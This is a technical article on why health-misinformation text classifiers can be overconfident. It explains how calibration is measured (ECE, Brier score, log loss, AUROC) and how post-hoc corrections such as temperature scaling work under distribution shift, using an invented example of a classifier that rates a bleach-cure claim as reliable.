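# Overconfident Text Classifiers on False Health Claims, and Calibration under Distribution Shift

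## What a classifier's confidence means and how its reliability is measured

A text classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort writing into a fixed set of categories. Health misinformation became a common target for such programs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Baris Schlicht, Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic detection of health misinformation*, gathered 43 computer science papers on the subject, more than half of which dealt with the pandemic. Most detectors attach a probability to each label they give. A platform can use that probability to decide which posts to hide, leave alone or send to a human reviewer, so it matters whether it reflects how often the label is correct.

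Di Sotto and Viviani (2022), in *Health Misinformation Detection in the Social Web*, adopt a definition of health misinformation that covers any factual claim about health that is currently false for lack of scientific evidence, whether or not its author meant harm. Baris Schlicht and colleagues count exaggerated accounts of real findings as well as claims that contradict current scientific knowledge. Under either definition, new evidence can change whether a claim counts as misinformation.

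The following discussion uses an invented example in which a classifier labels the post "Drinking diluted bleach cures COVID-19" reliable with a probability of 0.99. Baris Schlicht and colleagues describe a similar real hoax, which claimed that bleach-based alcohol kills the virus. It put hundreds of people in hospital and caused deaths in some countries.

### From a post to a probability

In a typical detector, a pre-trained language model turns the post into a long list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into one score for each label. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two of the seven misinformation detectors they tested in *Truth over Tricks* this way, using the language models BERT and DeBERTa. The scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative, and have no meaning by themselves.

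The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With the two labels "reliable" and "false" and their logits $z_r$ and $z_f$:

$$P(\text{reliable}) = \frac{e^{z_r}}{e^{z_r}+e^{z_f}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_r-z_f)}}$$

In the right-hand form, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the bleach post gets 2.9 for "reliable" and −1.7 for "false", the difference is 4.6, $e^{-4.6}$ is about 0.01, and the probability of "reliable" is about 0.99. A difference of 2.2 would give 0.90, and 6.9 would give 0.999. Near the top of the scale, a modest change in the logits therefore separates "fairly sure" from "practically certain". The two probabilities add up to one for any input, so the classifier divides the full probability between "reliable" and "false"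 even for a soup recipe or a string of random letters.

Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chooses. For a two-label task, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, write it as $\max(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the labels, so it is never below 0.5. Confidence doesn't show which label the classifier chose, so a post with a confidence of 0.99 could be labeled either false or reliable. When that difference matters, the useful quantity is P(false), the probability of the label "false". For the bleach post, P(false) is 0.01, which means the classifier labels it reliable with a confidence of 0.99.

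During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability the network gives to the correct label shrinks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected penalty is lowest only when the network's outputs equal the true frequencies of the labels for each input. A score of 0.99 from a perfectly trained network would therefore mean that texts of that kind carried the label "reliable" 99 times in 100. Real networks only approximate this, and which texts a network treats as alike depends on the representations it has learned.

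The labels a classifier learns from may not match medical truth. Di Sotto and Viviani describe how two widely used COVID-19 datasets were labelled. CoAID takes its credible news articles from nine trusted sources, including the World Health Organization and the Mayo Clinic, and its false ones from lists of myths on fact-checking pages. ReCOVery counts an article as reliable if its website scores above set thresholds with two services that rate news sites, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. No medical expert judged the articles. Strictly speaking, a classifier trained on ReCOVery estimates how often a given kind of writing appeared on well-rated websites. Medical plausibility affects that estimate only as far as the wording and labels reflect it.

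### Calibration and distribution shift

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues put the condition as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

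A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help tell them apart. Similarly, if 30% of health posts are false, a detector that gives every post a P(false) of 0.3 is calibrated but never flags any of them.

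Calibration is also defined relative to a particular population of texts. A classifier that is calibrated on one population can be miscalibrated on another, even if its weights stay the same. Such a change in population is called distribution shift, and statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. A detector trained on COVID-19 articles undergoes covariate shift when it has to classify posts about mpox. Whether a given mpox claim is true has not changed, but the detector had no labelled examples of such claims to learn from.

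Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the texts within each label look the same as before. Suppose that one health post in ten is false in an ordinary month and one in two during an outbreak. A post whose wording is equally common among true and false claims should get a P(false) of 0.10 in the first month and 0.50 in the second. A classifier trained on data from the ordinary month will keep returning 0.10 unless someone adjusts for the new share of false claims. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a clinical parallel, in which the same symptoms indicate the disease more often during a pandemic than they did before.

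Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. The same survey mentions chest X-rays with a certain patchy pattern, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In text, a post advising healthy people against face masks matched much official advice in early 2020 but contradicted it some months later. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the training data and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

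A new health topic usually brings more than one type of distribution shift. A new disease changes the vocabulary and very likely the share of false claims, and the science also changes for some months. The terms for these shifts are not used consistently. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also illustrates label shift with the appearance of a new class.

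### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

The simplest check of calibration is to group predictions with similar scores and count how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group. A reliability diagram plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis and this observed frequency on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. When the horizontal axis shows confidence, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

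Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, report the figures behind such a check for a misinformation detector that covers health among other subjects. Their system has the language model GPT-4o mini score each text on 19 features, such as emotional language and logical inconsistency, and a simple statistical model turns the scores into P(false). On 153 test texts the counts were these:

| P(false) | Texts | Share that were false |
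|---|---|---|
| below 0.15 | 35 | 0.09 |
| 0.15–0.34 | 28 | 0.32 |
| 0.35–0.49 | 11 | 0.36 |
| 0.50–0.64 | 18 | 0.56 |
| 0.65–0.79 | 13 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 and above | 48 | 0.88 |

The share of false texts rises with the score and is mostly close to it, which is a respectable result. In the lowest band, where the system's verdict is "very likely true", three of the 35 texts were false. The samples are also small, and with 13 texts in a band, the 95% interval around a share of 0.85 runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.96. Spitale and Germani set the band edges using calibration curves from the same test texts they then used to check the bands, so the agreement is probably somewhat overstated. The test texts are a random fifth of the full collection, so the test doesn't show how well the scores hold up on unfamiliar kinds of text.

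Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Guo and colleagues, who made it the usual yardstick for neural networks, take it from earlier work by Naeini and others. One divides the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and for each bin $B_m$ takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

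$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration. The introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same formula and recommends that risk-averse users also check the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

A detector that assigns every post the base rate as its probability gets an ECE of zero, so ECE is not enough on its own. ECE on confidence also pools all labels, so overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a classifier makes 200 predictions with confidence 0.90, half of them "reliable" and half "false". If the "false" labels are right 98% of the time and the "reliable" labels only 82%, overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero, although the classifier is overconfident when it labels posts "reliable".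 *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a stricter standard, class-wise calibration, which checks the probability of each label separately and so rules out this kind of cancellation. This standard seems right for a health detector, because wrongly labeling a post "reliable" is usually the more dangerous mistake.

### Brier score and log loss

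Two older measures do without bins. Let $p_i$ be P(false) for post $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the post is false and 0 if it is not. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared distance between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Log loss, the penalty that training reduces, can also serve as a test measure:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

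Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. A detector that always outputs 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. Both are strictly proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

Brier scores combine accuracy and calibration, so a poorly calibrated detector can score as well as a perfectly calibrated one. A detector that always reports a confidence of 0.82 and is right 82% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is about 0.15. A detector that always reports 0.99 but is right only 85% of the time is badly overconfident, yet it gets about the same score because its higher accuracy offsets its overconfidence. Spitale and Germani obtained Brier scores of 0.147 on short texts and 0.163 on long ones and read them as a sign of good calibration. These scores do show that the probabilities carry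 information, but the evidence for calibration has to come from the table above. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also notes that a perfectly calibrated model does not usually reach a Brier score of zero.

The Brier score and log loss differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. The bleach post, with a P(false) of 0.01, adds 0.98 to the sum in the Brier score. The maximum is 1, so raising the classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 would hardly change the penalty. In log loss, the same post adds 4.6, and it would add 9.2 at a confidence of 0.9999. At a confidence of exactly 1, the penalty would be infinite. Lane considers it a flaw that single data points can dominate the total, especially where some of the "correct" labels are wrong, though such a severe penalty may seem right for a claim about drinking bleach. Collections that inherit their labels from the website are likely to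 contain some wrong labels.

### Ranking errors and counting the confident ones

Often the practical question is whether low confidence picks out the mistakes, so that people can check those first. The AUROC of confidence measures this. (AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a general measure of ranking.) Take one correct prediction and one wrong prediction at random; the AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting one half:

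$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i>c_j \mid i \text{ correct},\ j \text{ wrong}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i=c_j \mid i \text{ correct},\ j \text{ wrong})$$

If three correct answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two wrong ones have 0.90 and 0.70, there are six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help separate correct answers from wrong ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this test as a baseline for softmax confidence. It also reported the average confidence of wrong answers to show how misleading raw confidence can be on its own.

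Ranking and calibration are separate properties. Tripling the differences between logits moves all the confidences towards 1 but leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, and that correcting its detection probabilities afterwards need not change the ranking. Recent systems tend to perform moderately on both. Liu and colleagues tested five current models on 9,852 items in which the task was to spot errors in AI-written or altered text. Each model returned a verdict with a probability, and the probabilities were overconfident and only moderately good at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

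The last measure concerns high-confidence errors, meaning wrong predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Liu and colleagues report the share of all errors that fall in this group, which is the share a platform would miss if it reviewed only predictions below 0.9. This differs from the proportion of high-confidence predictions that are wrong, which a reader would need in order to judge how far to trust a single confident answer.

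The difference matters when interpreting results like those in *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026), a study of classifiers that search computer logs for signs of failure. In one series of networks, accuracy stayed above 99.9% and both ECE and Brier score were tiny, but the average confidence on wrong predictions rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the networks grew. Li and colleagues see a gap in reliability that the usual metrics miss, and they are right for an operator who relies on confidence to catch missed failures. But some of the pattern follows from arithmetic. If a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.999 and is right 999 times in 1,000, it is perfectly calibrated, even though its one error also has a confidence of 0.999. AUROC measures how well confidence separates errors from correct predictions, which this classifier's confidence cannot do.

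### How the choice of bins biases ECE

ECE depends on how one draws the bins, and the resulting bias can go either way.

Wide bins hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that half the predictions in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have a confidence of 0.91 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin shows no gap, even though every prediction's confidence is off by 0.09. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, and they constructed cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In practice, for an image classifier whose probabilities they had already corrected, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that.

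Narrow bins instead make the calibration error look too large, because each holds few predictions and chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 20 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 usually won't get exactly 16 right, and its accuracy will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.07. The ECE formula takes absolute values, so an upward gap in one bin cannot offset a downward gap in another. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time, and found that the ECE was systematically too high.

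The placement of the bins also matters. Bins usually have equal width, but neural networks make most of their predictions with high confidence, so the top bin holds nearly all of them and the others hold a handful each. In a two-label task with ten bins from 0 to 1, the lower half stays empty. Roelofs and colleagues found consistently less bias with bins that each hold the same number of predictions. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second classifier, which learns from the probabilities how often each label is correct.

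Even with these repairs, measuring calibration takes a lot of data. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, it took more than 10,000 predictions to detect a miscalibration of two percentage points, and with fewer than 500, only miscalibration above ten points could be detected reliably. Many test sets for health claims are that small. Lane notes that the measured ECE falls as the test set grows, even if the model's quality stays the same. A detector tested on 5,000 familiar claims and 150 claims about a new disease would therefore look worse on the new disease even if it were equally well calibrated on both. A fair comparison uses samples of equal size or estimates how much of the gap chance alone would produce.

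### An average that hides a topic

An overall figure can hide poor calibration on one topic, as a second invented example shows. A detector judges 1,000 claims, all with a confidence of 0.95. On 900 of them, about familiar topics, it is right 95% of the time. On the other 100, about a topic absent from its training data, it is right 55% of the time.

All the claims have the same confidence, so they fall in one bin. The detector gets 855 familiar claims and 55 new ones right, 910 in all. Accuracy is 0.91, confidence is 0.95, and the ECE is 0.04, which many developers would accept. On the 100 new claims alone, the ECE is 0.40. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, because at a confidence of 0.95, random variation would typically move the accuracy on 100 claims by about two percentage points.

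| | Familiar (900) | Unseen topic (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Log loss | 0.20 | 1.38 | 0.32 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 90 of 90 |

The new topic accounts for a tenth of the claims and half of the errors. On this topic, the detector's Brier score and log loss are worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 it would get by always answering 0.5. This problem is visible only when the claims are split by topic. The maximum calibration error doesn't reveal it, because with a single bin it equals the average calibration error. Adding bins wouldn't help, because the two groups of claims have identical confidence.

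If the detector is instead right on 99% of the familiar claims, still with a confidence of 0.95, it is slightly underconfident on them. This offsets part of its overconfidence on the new topic, so the overall ECE drops to 0.004 even though the detector is just as overconfident on the new topic as before.

*FALCON-Discover* (2026) searched for groups of predictions with misplaced confidence on several benchmarks and found that dangerous overconfidence can be concentrated in small, identifiable subsets of the test set instead of spread evenly across it. The concentration was strong in several settings, but results were mixed where better predictors accounted for the local structure and hard to interpret where confident errors were rare.

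### What one absurd answer proves

A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in every 100 claims to which it gives a confidence of 0.99. Over a million such claims, it makes 10,000 confident mistakes, and some of them will look ridiculous. The bleach post therefore does not prove that the classifier's probabilities are miscalibrated. Lane makes the general point that a single answer is either right or wrong, so any confidence short of certainty will differ from the outcome by some amount, and that difference does not show whether the classifier is calibrated. People also tend to find such examples by looking for them. Someone who tries fifty outrageous posts and publishes the one the classifier got wrong has shown only that it can fail.

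Judging whether a confidence score is reliable requires knowing the error rate among all claims with that score. Even 100 labeled claims can be too few to estimate it well. Among 100 claims with a confidence of 0.99, a calibrated classifier makes four or more errors less than 2% of the time, so four errors are reasonable grounds to suspect overconfidence. Finding no errors is weaker evidence of calibration, because even if the true error rate were 3%, three times the rate implied by the score, about one in twenty samples of 100 claims would contain no errors.

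The claims also have to come from the right population. If a classifier is reliable at 0.99 confidence on vaccine news, that does not show it is reliable at 0.99 on home remedies, as the case of the unseen topic shows, so a critic of the bleach answer should collect claims about remedies. The collection must also include true claims. In a test set made up entirely of dangerous falsehoods, every "reliable" label is an error, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to fail completely. Such a set measures how many falsehoods get through, which is useful to know but different from calibration.

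Calibration also gives every claim equal weight. A wrong answer about the vitamin content of kale counts as much as a wrong answer about bleach, though a platform may reasonably find the second unacceptable however rarely it occurs. Better probabilities would not resolve this objection, because it concerns how much harm an error does.

If a classifier is wrong far more than 1% of the time on claims about remedies to which it assigns a confidence of 0.99, there are four possible explanations, and more than one may apply. First, the logits may be on the wrong scale, so that the lead of 4.6 should have been much smaller. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on labelled data, would then correct the probabilities. Second, the classifier may have learned shortcuts, such as a sober tone or the house style of well-rated websites, and would need training that breaks the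 link between those features and the labels. Third, it may be unable to detect that a post is unlike its training data. It then needs out-of-distribution detection, a separate score for unfamiliarity that can be used to withhold a confident answer. Fourth, the wording of a claim may not contain the information needed to judge it, in which case the solution is claim verification, which compares the claim with medical evidence.

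## The view that the scores are on the wrong scale and can be corrected

A classifier can sort posts well and still give them badly scaled probabilities. On this view, training makes the gaps between many logits too large by about the same factor, so a single number could correct them all. The bleach post's gap of 4.6 is one example. The argument relies on a property of log loss (also called cross-entropy) and on experiments in which a one-number correction removed most of the measured calibration error.

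### Why training inflates the logits

With two labels, the log loss on a training example depends only on $m$, the lead of the correct label's logit over the other one:

$$\text{loss}(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m})$$

The classifier chooses the correct label as soon as its lead $m$ is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, ever more slowly. A lead of 2.3 gives a loss of 0.0955 and a lead of 4.6 gives 0.0100, though the decision is the same. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can therefore always lower the loss further by scaling up all the logits.

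Overconfidence increases the loss on posts from outside the training data. Suppose a hypothetical detector labels every training post and 90% of new posts correctly, and always scores its chosen label 2.3 above the other. Further training doubles this gap to 4.6 on every post. The loss on the training posts falls by nine tenths, but the average loss on new posts rises from 0.33 to 0.47 because the loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.4 to 4.6. Confidence rises from 0.91 to 0.99, while accuracy on new posts stays at 90%.

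Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping early would have given better probabilities but lower accuracy, which is a good reason to finish training and correct the probabilities afterwards. The temperature needed for the correction rose throughout training, as expected if the logits kept growing.

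Guo and colleagues also found higher calibration error in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these features cause overconfidence. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report that in simpler models, which theorists can analyse exactly, calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows, so size alone is a poor explanation for overconfidence.

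### From Platt scaling to modern networks

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea of correcting scores after training to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested probability forecasts by fitting a single multiplier to them. A multiplier below one meant the forecasts were too extreme.

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw score shows which side of a boundary an example falls on but has no meaning as a probability. He left the trained machine alone and fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores. For a detector with a score $z = z_f - z_r$, the curve is

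$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The number $a$ stretches or shrinks the scores, and $b$ shifts them all towards one label. Both are fitted by minimizing log loss on labelled examples. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, explain that Platt replaced the targets 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme ones, which matters with small samples. With 100 examples of each label, the targets are 0.990 and 0.010, which keeps the fit from pushing probabilities all the way to 0 or 1.

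Neural networks did not seem to need correction at first. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-label problems, with 4,000 cases for training and 1,000 for calibration. Support vector machines gave probabilities too close to 0.5, and Platt scaling improved them greatly. Naive Bayes, which treats all features as independent, gave probabilities that were too extreme. The neural networks were well calibrated, and correcting their probabilities made them slightly worse.

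Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found the opposite for newer designs. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a type from 1998 had an error rate of 45% and an ECE of 4.9%. The 110-layer network cut the error rate to 28%, but its ECE was 16.5%. Guo and colleagues then tested several corrections on image and text datasets. They fitted each correction on held-out data and measured ECE with 15 bins on a separate test set. The results for text, which matter most here, were these:

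| Text dataset | Test error | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 News (articles in 20 categories) | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% | 5.52% |
| Reuters (articles in 8 topics) | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.15% |
| Film reviews, 2 sentiment labels | 11.81% | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.65% |
| Film reviews, 5 sentiment labels | 49.50% | 6.71% | 2.56% | 1.65% |

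Temperature scaling roughly halved the average calibration error on 20 News and reduced it by more than half on the film reviews. It didn't help on Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated. But the largest gap in any bin grew from 14 to 25 percentage points on Reuters, and from 28 to 45 on the five-label reviews. Guo and colleagues warn that this worst-bin figure is very sensitive to the choice of bins and unsuited to small test sets. Log loss, which needs no bins, fell on all four datasets.

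The best evidence that the scores are on the wrong scale comes from vector scaling, a more flexible correction that Guo and colleagues also tried. It gives each label its own multiplier and offset, so it could have corrected some labels far more than others. But the multipliers it learned were nearly equal, which made it almost the same as dividing every score by one number. The text networks in these tests were small by current standards, though, and none was a transformer, the design behind BERT and later language models.

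### Temperature scaling step by step

The procedure is short:

1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Collect labelled posts that played no part in training, and record the classifier's logits for them.
3. Find the number $T$, the temperature, that gives the lowest average log loss on these posts when it divides every logit.
4. In use, divide the logits of each new post by $T$ before applying softmax.

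With two labels, this gives

$$P_T(\text{reliable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_r-z_f)/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even. As $T$ grows, all labels approach equal probability. A chatbot's temperature setting uses the same division, but people choose its value by hand to control how random the text is.

The search in step 3 is easy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$ with a single lowest point, as long as the classifier gets at least one calibration post wrong. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in a fraction of a second. For the invented detector with a lead of 4.6 on every post and an accuracy of 90%, the best temperature is about 2.1, which lowers its confidence to 0.90.

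If the classifier gets every calibration post right, the best temperature is zero, which makes every answer certain. With a small calibration set this can happen by luck, and the correction then makes overconfidence worse. As a simple safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1. Step 2 requires fresh posts for the same reason. If a network has fitted its training posts almost perfectly, its high confidence on them looks justified.

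Dividing the bleach post's scores by a temperature of 2 cuts the lead of "reliable" from 4.6 to 2.3. The probability of "reliable" falls from 0.99 to 0.91, and P(false) rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Halving the lead takes the square root of the odds, which fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The log loss on the post drops from 4.6 to 2.4, but the label is still wrong, and at 0.91 it still counts as a high-confidence error. No temperature can change the label, because dividing both scores by the same positive number never changes which is larger.

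### Offsets, staircases and softer targets

For two labels, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as Platt scaling with the offset $b$ fixed at zero. Flach notes in a tutorial on calibration that a classifier can be overconfident about one label and underconfident about the other. The offset matters in that case because all the classifier's probabilities need to move in the same direction.

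The detector in the earlier example, which had a confidence of 0.90 throughout, fits this description. Its "false" labels were right 98% of the time and its "reliable" labels 82%. Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of both labels equally, so it cannot help. Platt scaling corrects both, with $a$ at about 1.23 and $b$ at about 1.19, but it also changes some labels. Any post with an original P(false) between about 0.28 and 0.50 would switch from "reliable" to "false", which may be welcome in a health detector. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes a label.

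Isotonic regression drops the S-shaped curve and assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the calibration posts by score and treats each post as its own group, with an average equal to its outcome, 1 for false and 0 for true. Wherever a group has a higher average than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and assigns the combined average to every post in the merged group. Six posts with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 end up with probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The result is a step function that can follow any rising curve.

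Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling because it can fit more shapes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, and that isotonic regression did as well or better from 1,000 upwards. With a small sample, isotonic regression can also produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, as in the six-post example, and a single post that contradicts one of them makes the log loss infinite. A team with a few hundred labelled claims about a new remedy would be safer using a method with one or two parameters.

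Label smoothing acts during training instead. The developer replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05. The loss on each example is then lowest when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a logit lead of 2.9. A larger lead increases the loss, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. Platt's softer targets do much the same for his two-parameter curve. But the developer picks the 0.95 without knowing how often the classifier will be wrong on new posts, so the smoothed network can still be overconfident or underconfident. Smoothing also requires retraining the network, which a platform using someone else's classifier may be unable to do.

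### Evidence from fact-checking

The clearest test on factual claims is in Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023). Soprano recalibrated E-BART, a transformer that reads a claim with evidence and returns a verdict and a written explanation. The claims came from e-FEVER, a general fact-checking dataset whose labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. Soprano fitted a temperature on 9,999 examples from the development set and tested it on the rest. ECE fell from 11.44% to 1.61%, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any of ten bins fell from 26.35% to 6.92%.

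This strongly supports the scale explanation on familiar data and extends the result to transformers. In two worked cases from the thesis, calibration lowered confidence from 0.987 to 0.851 for a correct verdict about an Indian soap opera, and from 0.550 to 0.432 for a wrong verdict about the age at which a king took the throne. Soprano presents the second as a case in which calibrated confidence warns the user, but the original 0.550 was already low enough to do that. Neither case shows the classifier being confidently wrong, as it is on the bleach post. E-BART also received evidence with each claim, and the examples used for fitting and testing came from the same collection.

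FakeSpotter, the detector built by Spitale and Germani, also supports this explanation. Its scores are fairly well scaled without a temperature correction, as the table of its risk bands showed. Its last step is logistic regression, which minimizes the same log loss as a neural network. But the regression has at most 19 inputs and a penalty on large coefficients, so it cannot fit all 611 training texts and then inflate its scores. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana likewise found logistic regression well calibrated without correction.

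FakeSpotter's middling scores were also informative, at least on familiar kinds of text. The system was wrong on 12 of the 29 test texts in the two bands around 0.5, but on only 20 of the 124 in the other bands.

Correcting the scores also depends on the quality of the calibration labels. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, studied BERT-type models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples labeled by 100 people each. Dogah fitted one temperature to the usual single label per example and another to the full spread of human answers. The second was roughly two to three and a half times as high. The temperature fitted to single labels left the models too confident where people disagreed, and so did isotonic regression. The better correction was still a temperature, so the result is stronger evidence against single labels than against the scale explanation.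 Health datasets that record one verdict per claim could also hide disagreement among experts.

### Wrong beliefs and decisions by threshold

An obvious objection is that temperature scaling doesn't change the classifier's judgement. With two labels, it preserves the ranking of claims, so a classifier that rates diluted bleach as a plausible cure will still do so. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an example from outside health. On a dataset of central-bank texts, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the language model Qwen3.5-Flash's stated confidence from 0.371 to 0.051. The Brier score improved from 0.397 to 0.252, about what a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. After scaling, the confidence was close to the model's accuracy on average but still almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

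The reply is that many decisions depend on where a probability falls relative to a threshold, and for those the scale matters. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, state the general principle: when the costs of errors vary, the best decisions require calibrated probabilities. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the harm of leaving a false post up and $C_{\text{hide}}$ the harm of hiding a true one. Hiding a post does less expected harm whenever

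$$P(\text{false}) > \frac{C_{\text{hide}}}{C_{\text{hide}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed falsehood about poisons does 19 times as much harm as a wrongly hidden post, the threshold for hiding a post is a P(false) of 0.05. The bleach post's uncorrected P(false) is 0.01, so it stays up. Scaling with a temperature of 2 raises its P(false) to 0.09, so the platform hides it, even though the classifier still labels it "reliable". The same reasoning applies to a threshold for human review.

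This is a good answer, but changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the posts, so the platform could have hidden the same ones by setting a threshold of about 0.003 on the uncorrected scores. Calibration lets the platform calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is, instead of finding it by trial and error. If the platform can only act on a fixed number of posts, such as the 1,000 with the highest P(false), the temperature makes no difference.

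The reply also works only if the corrected probability is right for the kind of post in question. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration data and the later data come from the same distribution, and refitting the temperature for a new domain requires labels from that domain. Even with labels from every topic, a single temperature can correct only the average. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, all with a confidence of 0.95, the detector was right on 95% of the familiar claims and 55% of the claims on the unseen topic. Fitting one temperature to all 1,000 claims gives a value of about 1.27, which lowers every confidence to 0.91 and the overall ECE to zero. Confidence is still 36 percentage points too high on the unseen topic, and it is now 4 points too low on the familiar ones.

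## The view that the classifier has learned style and source instead of truth

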